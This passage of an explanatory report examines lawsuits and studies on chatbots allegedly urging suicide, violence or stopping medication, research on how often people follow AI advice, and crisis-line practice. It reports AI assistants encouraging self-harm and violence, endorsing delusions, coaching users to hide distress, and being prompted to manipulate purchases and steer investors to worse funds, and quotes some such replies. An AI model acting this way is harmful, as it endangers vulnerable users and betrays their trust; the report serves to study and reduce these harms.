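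In a court filing in November 2025, OpenAI denied causing Raine's death. It said that he had misused the product, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. As in the Gavalas case, the two sides mostly dispute which messages mattered, not whether the assistant wrote them.

A newer suit contains a similar allegation about a younger child. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) is an account by lawyers for a 13-year-old girl who used Gemini on a Chromebook from her school. They sued on 4 November 2026, alleging that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress and self-harm from her family. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* places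 the case in federal court in California. Unlike Raine, Emma is alive, so she may be able to explain what she took the messages to mean and why she did what they said.

### Calling death something else

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother in Alabama, died by suicide in June 2025. She had started using ChatGPT six months earlier for emails and expenses. Her family sued OpenAI in California a year after her death. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced her belief that she was a prophet, even after she told it that she had been in hospital for her mental health and feared she was delusional. They also allege that when she raised the subject of suicide, its answer included "This is not suicide. This is surrender."

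She was already considering suicide, and the reply uses a religious name for the act in place of the word that might have frightened her. Neither of its sentences is an instruction, but a reasonable reader who knew the conversation would probably take the reply as approval at least, and perhaps as urging. A filter that searches for approval of suicide might let it through because it is worded as a denial that suicide is the topic.

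Madison's remark that she feared she was delusional was also a chance to suggest getting help. A friend might have offered to ring her doctor. According to the complaint, ChatGPT instead told her that she was prophetic, not delusional. OpenAI did not reply to Harrison Dupré's request for comment. The suit concerns GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model known for flattering its users.

Gavalas's father similarly alleges that Gemini described his son's death as a way to join the AI. For someone in psychosis, this may be more dangerous than an order to die because it gives death a purpose that fits what the person already believes.

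### Stopping a treatment

*OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Hill, October 2026) reports on a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. The Wan family allege that ChatGPT encouraged their daughter to stop taking her medicine before she died in February.

Headline words like "coached" and "encouraged" are too vague for a reviewer. They could mean that ChatGPT approved the user's existing decision to come off the drug, gave her a schedule for doing so, or was the first to suggest it. A company might need a different fix for each. The full conversation would show which of these happened.

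Blaming the reply for the death also requires that ChatGPT led her to stop the drug and that stopping it led to her death. Doctors can investigate whether stopping it did, because suddenly stopping epilepsy medicine is known to cause dangerous seizures. It is harder to establish that ChatGPT led her to stop, since many patients stop taking their medicine without consulting a person or a chatbot.

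### Planning violence

The people who sue over violence are often not the ones who used the assistant. DeBois (2026) reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* that a Pennsylvania woman injured in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in federal court in October 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role. The Raines could read their son's conversations after he died, but a stranger injured by a gunman has to get the gunman's conversations from the police or through the courts, which makes it harder to say at the outset exactly what the assistant wrote.

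Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a North Carolina suit with more specific allegations. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then produced a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it. By writing such a plan, ChatGPT would have endorsed the murder as well as directing the steps. But according to the complaint, the delusions came before the plan, so refusing to write it would still have left her believing that her husband was a threat.

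In 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, and then himself. Her heirs are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. As O'Brien reports it, their case rests mainly on the allegation that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother. Directing a man's fears at a particular person may lead him to attack her even if the assistant never tells him to.

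### Where the suits stand

The table gives the latest reported stage of each suit as of December 2026. Several may have moved on since the dates shown.

| Case | Assistant | Main allegation about its replies | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setzer | Character.AI | Encouraged suicidal thoughts in role-play | Settled in January 2026, no admission of liability |
| Raine | ChatGPT | Helped plan a suicide and advised hiding a warning sign | Filed August 2025; still contested in mid-2026 |
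| Adams | ChatGPT | Intensified delusions about the victim | Filed December 2025; open in March 2026 |
| Gavalas | Gemini | Ordered missions, then urged suicide | Filed March 2026; first conference due in June 2026 |
| Madison | ChatGPT | Presented suicide as religious surrender | Filed June 2026 |
| Wan | ChatGPT | Encouraged stopping epilepsy medicine | Filing reported in October 2026 |
| Florida State University | ChatGPT | Played a part in a mass shooting | Filing reported in October 2026 |
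| North Carolina | ChatGPT | Wrote a plan for a murder | Filed; no later stage reported |
| Emma | Gemini | Helped plan a suicide and coached concealment | Filed November 2026; in federal court |

The Setzer suit is the only one in the table that has ended, and it ended without a finding on the facts. Rulings on free speech and liability are discussed with the law on urging a person to act.

### What 19 people's chat logs contain

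A complaint quotes a few messages from each conversation, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. They came from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and about 12% with GPT-5, both now old models.

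Around half the logs contained invented science, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and around half contained talk of the AI being sentient. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees therefore had to die. That user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The team read through samples of the logs, drew up 53 possible codes and reduced them to 28. Each code marks a feature of a single message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers used an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label other text. They gave the judge each message along with the three before it, and it scored how well the message matched a code on a scale from 0 to 10. For most codes, a message counted as a match if it scored at least 7.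 For codes about harm, it needed at least 9.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each one. The judge matched the majority label on 77.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly more, scoring 0.61 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

The researchers were more careful with users' crisis messages, and two of them read every message that the judge had flagged as suicidal or violent. They kept 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent, and rejected the rest as false alarms. This check could not catch messages that the judge had missed, such as a suicidal remark phrased as a euphemism.

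For each confirmed message, the researchers then checked whether certain kinds of reply appeared within the next three messages. The paper gives percentages, but readers can work out the counts from its formula.

| Confirmed user messages | What the chatbot did within three messages | Paper's estimate | Implied count | Flags that people confirmed, out of 10 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 suicidal | Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 47 | 5 |
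| 69 suicidal | Discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help | 56.4% | 40 | 7 |
| 69 suicidal | Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 | 3 |
| 82 violent | Acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% | 50 | 3 |
| 82 violent | Discouraged violence | 16.7% | 14 | 3 |
| 82 violent | Encouraged or facilitated violence | 33.3% | 28 | 3 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a chatbot could sympathise with a user and encourage them in the same few messages.

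The paper contradicts itself about violence. A figure and the introduction put the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged it at a third, but a sentence in the results gives 17% for "encouraging or facilitating violence". The sentence is almost certainly a slip. The paper estimates each share as

estimate = (s + a) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of crisis messages, s is how many of them were followed by the reply in question, and a is a small correction for how common such replies are overall, which here is close to zero. With 82 violent messages, 28 cases of encouragement give 28/84, or 33.3%, and 14 cases of discouragement give 14/84, or 16.7%. The 17% in the text therefore matches the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. An online summary of the conference version, by Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), also gives 33.3% for encouragement.

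So the right figure is a third, but it is less certain than it looks. The researchers read every crisis message from users but relied on the judge to classify the replies. In the check of 560 messages, people agreed with the judge on only three of the ten replies it had flagged as facilitating violence, and on three of ten for self-harm. If that rate held for the replies in the table, the 28 would shrink to eight or nine and the seven to about two. That discount is probably too large, because a reply that comes straight after a threat is more likely to be about violence than one drawn from anywhere in the logs. The figure for discouraging violence also relies on the judge, so the chatbots may have discouraged it even less often than the paper suggests.

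The crisis messages also came from few people. Only three participants sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more of the violent ones. Replies within one long conversation are not independent, because a chatbot that has taken on a vengeful persona is likely to stay in it. Jared Moore, the paper's first author, told Futurism that these exchanges were "edge cases" among the participants, but that the failures were "obviously concerning".

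### How few of the replies are plain orders

The paper can't show how many of the harmful replies were directives, because its codes group methods, instructions and encouragement together. The examples it prints suggest bare orders were uncommon. One user had threatened to kill employees of an AI company that he blamed for the death of his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted revenge, "do it with her beside you". Another reply told a user "You should burn it all down", but only if "they" had taken a certain woman's face and voice. A third reply was a prophecy, "You. Will. Release.", which the researchers labelled as facilitating self-harm.

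A reviewer using the five questions would label at least the first two as directives, but a filter for commands might miss all three because each attaches the push to a condition or a prediction. The user may not notice the condition. One participant wrote, "She told me to kill them I will try." "She" may have been a chatbot persona, and if so, this user took whatever it had written as an order.

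Replies that encouraged harm were also a tiny part of what these users read. Across all the logs, the judge flagged 106 replies as facilitating self-harm, 179 as facilitating violence, and 59,822 as endorsing a delusion, roughly 200 times as many as the other two combined. Most of the replies flagged for harm did not come just after a confirmed crisis message, so a safeguard that activates only when a user mentions suicide or violence would have missed them.

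The codes leave out some important directives. One example the codebook gives of a reply that does not facilitate self-harm tells a user that they are free to stop their medication unless a court has ordered them to take it. The researchers reason that stopping is "not clearly harmful absent further context". That is fair for a single message, but it means we can learn little from their counts about the kind of reply at issue in the Wan case.

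### Whether the assistant caused the harm

Edelson told McHugh that chatbots had pushed people "into doing things that they would not have otherwise done". A family has to prove this, and a transcript alone is rarely enough. It can show what the assistant wrote, and sometimes that the person did it soon afterwards, but not what the person would have done that night if the assistant had written something else or if they had never opened it.

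A made-up example shows how little one can conclude from the cases. Among 1,000 users in equally severe crisis, an assistant encourages self-harm in its replies to 100 and does not in its replies to the other 900.

| | Users | Deaths if the replies have no effect | Deaths if the replies triple the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraged self-harm | 100 | 2 | 6 |
| Did not | 900 | 18 | 18 |

If the replies have no effect, 2% of each group die. Two families still find horrifying messages on a dead relative's phone, and both may sue. If the replies triple the risk, six families find such messages, and about four of the six deaths would not have happened without the replies. No one can tell from a single transcript which of these cases it came from, or whether the death was one of those four. That requires comparing the death rate with that of the 900 other users, whose conversations the courts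 and newspapers never see.

Moore and colleagues have no such comparison group. Their participants volunteered because they or their families believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. The interviews add detail but have the same limitation. Neither study can show how often ordinary users with the same troubles receive the same replies and come to no harm.

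The number of known deaths is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 100 million people use an assistant in a year, and 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide even if it did not exist, that is 10,000 deaths, and some of those people will have talked to the assistant about dying. Nineteen known cases would be few by comparison. That count may also be far too low, because a death enters a database only if somebody opens the logs and tells a journalist or a lawyer.

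Illness makes the comparison harder still. Raine was depressed, Madison had been in hospital, and Gavalas was in the middle of a divorce. A person who is getting worse writes darker messages, and an assistant inclined to agree will give darker replies, so the sickest people would get the worst replies even if the replies did no damage. Sharma and colleagues' finding that distorting conversations are more common among vulnerable users could have the same explanation. Lawyers know this matters, which is presumably why Emma's describe her as "previously active, well-adjusted" and OpenAI stressed Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

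But an earlier illness does not rule out the assistant as a cause, since both can be causes of the same death. A sentence that might do nothing to a healthy reader may be enough to lead someone who is already close to acting to do so. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore similarly said that the chatbots' warmth and flattery can destabilise a user who is "primed for delusion".

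The order of events can also mislead. Moore and colleagues found that after a user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The researchers accept that the romance may have kept people talking, or that it may have been more likely to develop among people who would have talked for a long time anyway.

Some acts are easier to trace to an assistant than a death is. Many people in despair think of suicide without prompting, but hardly anyone would decide on their own to wait at a particular storage site for a truck carrying a robot. If the full logs show that Gemini named the place and the truck before Gavalas did, it would be very hard to argue that he would have gone there anyway, whatever one concludes about his death three days later. The same reasoning applies to Raine, who said he wanted to leave a warning sign and changed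 his mind after ChatGPT told him not to. Nobody can know whether his parents would have noticed the sign in time.

Investigators who want to establish cause should therefore start with the odd, specific acts and check whether the user or the assistant mentioned each one first. To learn how much assistants change the risk of death, researchers would need records of similar users who received different replies, which the companies hold. Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including borderline cases with no reported harm.

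## How often people do what an assistant tells them

Lawsuits and shared chat logs usually come to light because someone acted on an assistant's advice, so they can't show how often people comply. If a user is told to stay off a medication and calls a pharmacist instead, there is no case to report. To measure compliance, researchers have to choose participants before anyone knows what they will do, give them advice, and then check what they did.

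### A trial of everyday advice

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring how often people follow an assistant's advice, in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. In July 2025, each participant talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of them came back and reported whether they had followed its advice.

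Participants first picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it, such as whether they often had trouble sleeping or felt undervalued at work. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of nine groups. In eight of the groups GPT-4o discussed the person's problem under a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. The prompts combined two versions of each of three features:

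- Safety: the short version told the model to keep the user safe. The long version told it to rely on evidence, check whether its advice could harm this particular user, refer to experts and make decisions together with the user.
- Actionability: one version told the model to act like a good friend and give any advice that might help. The other told it to act like a skilled counsellor or doctor and to make its advice specific, such as avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed.
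- Personal data: half the prompts included the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem.

The ninth group was the control. Its members talked about their hobbies with a chatbot that had no instructions about giving advice.

At follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Personal data, the only one of the three features with a reliable effect, raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to eight percentage points.

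Prompting the model to give more actionable advice made no reliable difference to whether people followed it. But the two versions may have looked much alike to readers, so concrete advice could still be more influential than vague advice. The actionable prompt made replies about 40 words longer but only slightly more likely to contain a suggestion. None of the prompts told the model to give orders, so the trial didn't test whether people follow orders more often than suggestions.

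People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice. Those with very severe problems were the least likely, but 62% of them still did. Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model grade how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each person's main piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, so the researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

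That conclusion may be too strong. A filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the high-stakes advice was presumably mostly sound, and it is sensible to follow sound advice on an important matter. Very little of the high-stakes advice was extreme. The researchers left the seven people in the highest band off their graph because there were too few to average.

Younger people, religious people and frequent chatbot users followed the advice more often. So did people whose chatbot flattered them more, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the overall sycophancy score showed no such link.

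Participants gained nothing lasting from the advice. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did improve more than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

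### What a "yes" at follow-up is worth

The figure for the control group is surprisingly high for people who had only chatted about their hobbies, partly because the control chatbot also gave advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Someone who talked about baking may have tried the recipe it recommended. But some people probably said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, or because they only half remembered the conversation.

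A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let f be the share of people who really followed the advice, and let y be the share of the others who said they had followed it when they hadn't. Then

reported share = f + (1 − f) × y, so f = (reported share − y) / (1 − y)

| Non-followers who say they followed (y) | Really followed advice on a personal problem | Really followed advice on a hobby |
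|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 60% |
| 30% | 65% | 42% |
| 59.5% | 40% | 0% |

The bottom row is the extreme case, in which nobody in the control group followed any advice. Even then, two in five people would have acted on a chatbot's advice about a personal problem after a single conversation. The calculation assumes that both groups exaggerated equally, which could be wrong because people may feel more pressure to claim progress with their health than with their baking.

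Even if participants had answered more honestly, neither the 75.6% nor the 16-point gap would measure how many people acted because of the advice, since the trial had no group that discussed the same problems without receiving any. A person whom GPT-4o told to walk more, for example, may already have been planning to.

### Changing an opinion and changing an act

Persuasion experiments can measure a chatbot's effect because they compare people who differ only in whether the chatbot tried to persuade them. Most of them measure opinions. Participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot or a person, and then rate it again.

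Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that recent models moved opinions about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. The models also beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. They seem to have won by writing more, since they wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and length, its advantage disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

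A person can agree with a chatbot and then do nothing, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. They had chatbots try to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions with their own name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and the treatment of pigs. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

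The experiments showed no sign that the approaches that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These are too few points to rule out a real link. The data for the eight strategies, for example, are compatible with any correlation from roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

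The comparison between strategies is more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the least effective way to get them to sign, adding 16.2 points. Helping them plan when, where and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies added 23.7.

In the petition experiments, opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same holds for riskier acts, a user who has half decided to stop a medicine doesn't need an argument for stopping. An assistant that approves and suggests stopping tonight could have more effect than one that lists the drug's side effects. This is a large extrapolation from petitions, which take a minute to sign and which most signers probably don't regret.

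The results for donations were similar. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, increased it by 6.6 pence.

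These effects fade. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers offered the donors a new chance to give after about four and a half months and could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation.

### Following a chatbot to a worse choice

Someone who gives to charity after talking to a chatbot has not obviously been harmed. Studies of shopping and investment come closer to testing whether people follow bad advice, because the chatbot promotes something for reasons unrelated to the user.

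Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that merely showed those titles first, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored title, 61.2% did.

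A sponsored book may still be good, so this experiment can't show that anyone chose badly. The experiment in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) can show this. Participants first decided how much to invest, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index but charged different fees. For any given investment, one fund paid more whatever the market did. Some participants got advice from a chatbot or a person randomly assigned to promote one of the funds.

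| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. If nobody moved against the advice, the plain chatbot persuaded 46% of the people who would have chosen well to choose badly (29.3 of 63.7 points), and about 65% of those who would have chosen badly to choose well (23.5 of 36.3 points). People resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, but many still followed it.

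Bad advice also swayed many people who would probably have chosen well alone. Among people who had invested larger amounts, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many of them may have simply chosen the fund with the lower management fee, a rule of thumb that happened to be right for large investments. People who rely on a rule of thumb may be easy to talk out of a correct choice. Choosing the worse fund also cost participants little, less than 10 pence on average by the paper's payoff formula.

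Evidence about medical choices is weaker. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investment or a food supplement. A control group instead read cards, which were also slanted. The chatbot got more people than the cards did to sign a petition and to stake a bonus on an investment, but not significantly more to give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

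That result doesn't mean that people ignore chatbots on health. The cards in the health experiment were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by other users, and participants found the chatbot repetitive on this subject. Participants were also choosing between two imaginary supplements, which is very different from deciding to stop lithium.

To comply, users also have to work out what the assistant is recommending. The University of Oxford describes a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues in which nearly 1,300 people read medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache after a night out, and decided whether to see a GP or go to hospital. Those who used a chatbot chose no better than those who used a search engine or their own judgment, although the models did well on standard tests. Users left out details the models needed, and the replies mixed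 good recommendations with poor ones. Users may not follow a protective instruction in the middle of such a reply because they don't recognise it as the important part.

### Deference to a perceived authority

People sometimes follow an instruction because of who gives it rather than the reasons for it. In Stanley Milgram's well-known experiment of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 men gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. An assistant lacks an experimenter's credentials, but it answers fluently on every subject, and the users who called Claude "Master" had clearly given it some kind of authority.

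Warnings have little effect, which is one sign of deference. Most participants in the UK trial reported following their advice even though they had been told that it came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution. When Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning. In the investment experiment, people who knew that a bank might profit from their choice followed its chatbot just as readily. The bank's name could have made the advice seem both more official and less trustworthy, so these effects may have cancelled out.

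But these people may simply have found the arguments convincing. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbots talked about fees in 90.8% of conversations and rarely appealed to their own expertise. A language model also scored each transcript for persuasiveness without being told who had written the advice, and those scores accounted for a considerable part of the chatbots' advantage over human advisers.

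In practice, it is hard to tell whether people are deferring to an assistant or being persuaded by its reasons. An investor who can't check a chatbot's calculation about fees, but accepts it because it sounds competent, is deferring even though the chatbot gave reasons. Researchers could separate deference from persuasion by giving the same instruction with and without reasons, and by varying whether it seems to come from an expert. None of these experiments did both, so it is plausible but not established that their results show people deferring to AI.

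### Reactance

Telling people what to do can also make them less likely to do it. Reactance, an idea the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, is the tendency to resist language that seems to take away one's freedom to choose, sometimes by doing the opposite of what it demands. It could explain why a description sometimes influences a person more than an order does.

Salvi and colleagues report what they take to be reactance. After choosing a book, people could keep it or swap it for a dollar. The researchers then revealed which titles they had been promoting and offered the swap again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first. The share barely changed in the group that had used the search page.

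Resentment is one possible explanation. Another is that a reader who learns that a chatbot recommended a thriller because of a random draw, and not because it suited her, has a good reason to want it less. The share also fell by 5 points among people who had seen the warning and the labels from the start. They had little left to learn about the promotion, so the explanation remains unclear.

In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as Gemini urged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They may have resented the pressure, or the model may have used these appeals mostly with people who were already resisting. Telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its policy replies that used such tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but on most measures the model did not persuade more people.

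Plain recommendations don't seem to put people off. In the investment experiment, advisers who clearly recommended a fund were about 35 percentage points more likely to succeed than those who didn't. But the investors had come for help with a choice they didn't much care about. Reactance should be stronger when someone already wants to do something else.

That condition is hard to create in a laboratory. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compares direct, polite and deliberately clumsy feedback from a chatbot, but its participants only imagine an intention, such as ordering a salty meal against dietary advice. Someone who is pretending to want the meal loses little freedom when told not to order it, so such experiments probably understate how much real users would resist.

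If reactance depends on what the user already wants, a person who has stopped lithium and feels incredible would welcome "Stay off it" but might strongly resist "Call your prescriber today", which threatens something they value. The dangerous instruction would be easier to follow than the protective one, even if both were equally blunt. No experiment has tested this on people in crisis, but it fits the finding that petition appeals worked mainly on people who already agreed. Crisis counsellors face the same difficulty when they decide how firmly to direct a caller.

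### From volunteers to people in crisis

The people in these studies were mostly paid volunteers who had one conversation of 7 to 20 minutes. Jonathan Gavalas used Gemini for about two months, and Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT over a long period. It would be wrong to apply the 75.6% figure to them, and it isn't obvious whether the rate for people like them would be higher or lower.

There is probably no single compliance rate for vulnerable users, because illness can make people more or less likely to follow advice. A severely depressed person may lack the energy to follow even good advice, such as booking an appointment. This might be one reason people with very severe problems followed advice less often in the UK trial. Someone in a manic episode has plenty of energy and may act immediately on any advice that suits their mood. A person in psychosis might refuse sensible suggestions but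 follow one that fits a delusion.

Months of use seem more likely to raise compliance. In the trial, about a page of personal data made a small difference, and Luettgau and colleagues think an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations could make a larger one. An earlier study of opinions by Hackenburg's group gives some reason for doubt, because it found that personalisation had only small effects, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Also, people who dislike a chatbot's advice can stop using it, so those still talking to it after six months are likely to be the ones who find its advice worth following.

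Persuasion fades over time, but that offers limited reassurance. A person who talks to an assistant every night hears its view again before the effect of the last conversation has worn off. A user may also act on an instruction before its effect fades, and some acts can't be undone.

The risk is real even if a developer doesn't know the exact rate. If an assistant gives a dangerous instruction to 1,000 people in crisis and this leads only 2% of them to comply, 20 people come to harm. In the experiments, ordinary people with no illness and little at stake often did what a chatbot suggested after a few minutes. Nothing in those results justifies assuming that the rate among people in crisis is close to zero.

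### Why nobody can test this directly

Researchers cannot ethically give people in crisis a harmful instruction and count how many follow it, so they rely on substitutes. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible. They used small sums of money and invented supplements instead, and left vulnerable groups to future work. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single structured conversation with the general population, also for ethical and safety reasons, and did not try to vary the severity of people's problems.

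Researchers can measure precisely how often healthy people do harmless things an assistant tells them to do. For dangerous acts by ill people, which matter more, they have only lawsuits and logs.

Researchers could still compare two replies that are both acceptable. Suppose people tell an assistant they have felt low and slept badly for a month. The assistant could tell half of them to book a GP appointment this week, and describe several options to the other half, including seeing a GP. With the participants' consent, researchers could use appointment records instead of self-report to check who went. The trial would show whether telling people to see a GP gets more of them to go than describing their options does, but not how many people would obey a dangerous order.

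## When crisis counsellors give directions and when they hold back

Counsellors on crisis lines have to get people to accept help without making them hang up, and those people may be frightened, drunk or determined to die. Crisis lines are telephone, text and chat services whose trained counsellors answer people in distress. The national line in the United States, the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, replaced the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline in July 2022. It links more than 200 local centres and has received more than 25 million contacts, according to SAMHSA (2026), the federal agency that funds it.

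Researchers have listened in on crisis calls for decades. The callers are in crisis, unlike the volunteers who chose e-books and funds, so these studies are the closest available evidence on how firmly to direct someone in danger. But almost all of them are correlational. Counsellors adapt to the caller, so a gentle style may look effective only because counsellors use it on easier calls.

### A call from start to finish

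Suppose a man rings late at night and says he can't see the point of anything any more. He has been drinking, and he has a supply of tablets in the kitchen.

The counsellor starts by listening, and may say little more than "That sounds exhausting." *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, the 988 Lifeline's guide to its rules, recommends asking about suicide within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a chat. Counsellors must ask every caller whether they have thought about suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. They can use their own words as long as they get the same information. The question about self-harm comes early because a caller who has already swallowed something harmful may need an ambulance.

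If the man says he has been thinking about suicide, the counsellor has to judge how close he is to acting. The Lifeline's method, which draws on the work of the psychologist Thomas Joiner, has four parts:

- Desire: how much he wants to die, including hopelessness and psychological pain.
- Intent: whether he has a plan, has made preparations or says he means to do it.
- Capability: whether he has the means, is drunk or has attempted suicide before.
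- Buffers: what might hold him back, such as other people, plans or a sense of purpose.

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) explain in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* that wanting to die is relatively common and doesn't signal imminent risk if the caller has neither intent nor capability. The buffers may determine whether the risk is imminent if he has one of them, but may make no difference if he has both. This caller has the desire and the tablets, so the counsellor needs to find out whether he means to take them tonight.

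The method is less exact than it sounds. Gould and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how much each part contributes to imminent risk. On nearly 40% of the calls that counsellors in their study judged most dangerous, the counsellors didn't know whether the caller had attempted suicide before. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from the organisation that runs 988, quotes an earlier critic who wrote that the word "imminence" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists".

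Next, the two of them agree on a safety plan, ideally in writing, with steps he can take when the thoughts come back. It covers the warning signs that a crisis is starting, ways to cope, distractions, friends and professionals he can contact, and how to make his home safer. The counsellor asks for his ideas before she offers her own, because he will have to use the plan. Before they hang up, she offers a follow-up call.

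The table marks where a counsellor in such a call asks, suggests or instructs. The wording is invented.

| Stage | What she might say | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | "I'm glad you rang. What has tonight been like?" | Asks |
| Suicide | "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | Asks |
| Risk | "Have you decided when? Is anyone with you?" | Asks |
| Tablets within reach | "Put them in another room while we talk." | Instructs |
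| Safety plan | "Who could you ring at night? Would your sister look after the tablets?" | Asks, then suggests |
| Follow-up | "May I call you tomorrow evening?" | Asks |
| Attempt under way | "Unlock the front door. The ambulance is coming." | Instructs |

On the Dutch chat line 113 Suicide Prevention, a triage worker tells visitors to keep some distance from lethal means during the chat. This is a protective directive about the next few minutes, and it comes before the counselling. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* (Janssen, van Raak and colleagues, 2022) describes how the worker first checks that it is safe to talk, and refers visitors to the emergency services if they can't be persuaded to keep that distance.

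### What observers heard on 617 calls

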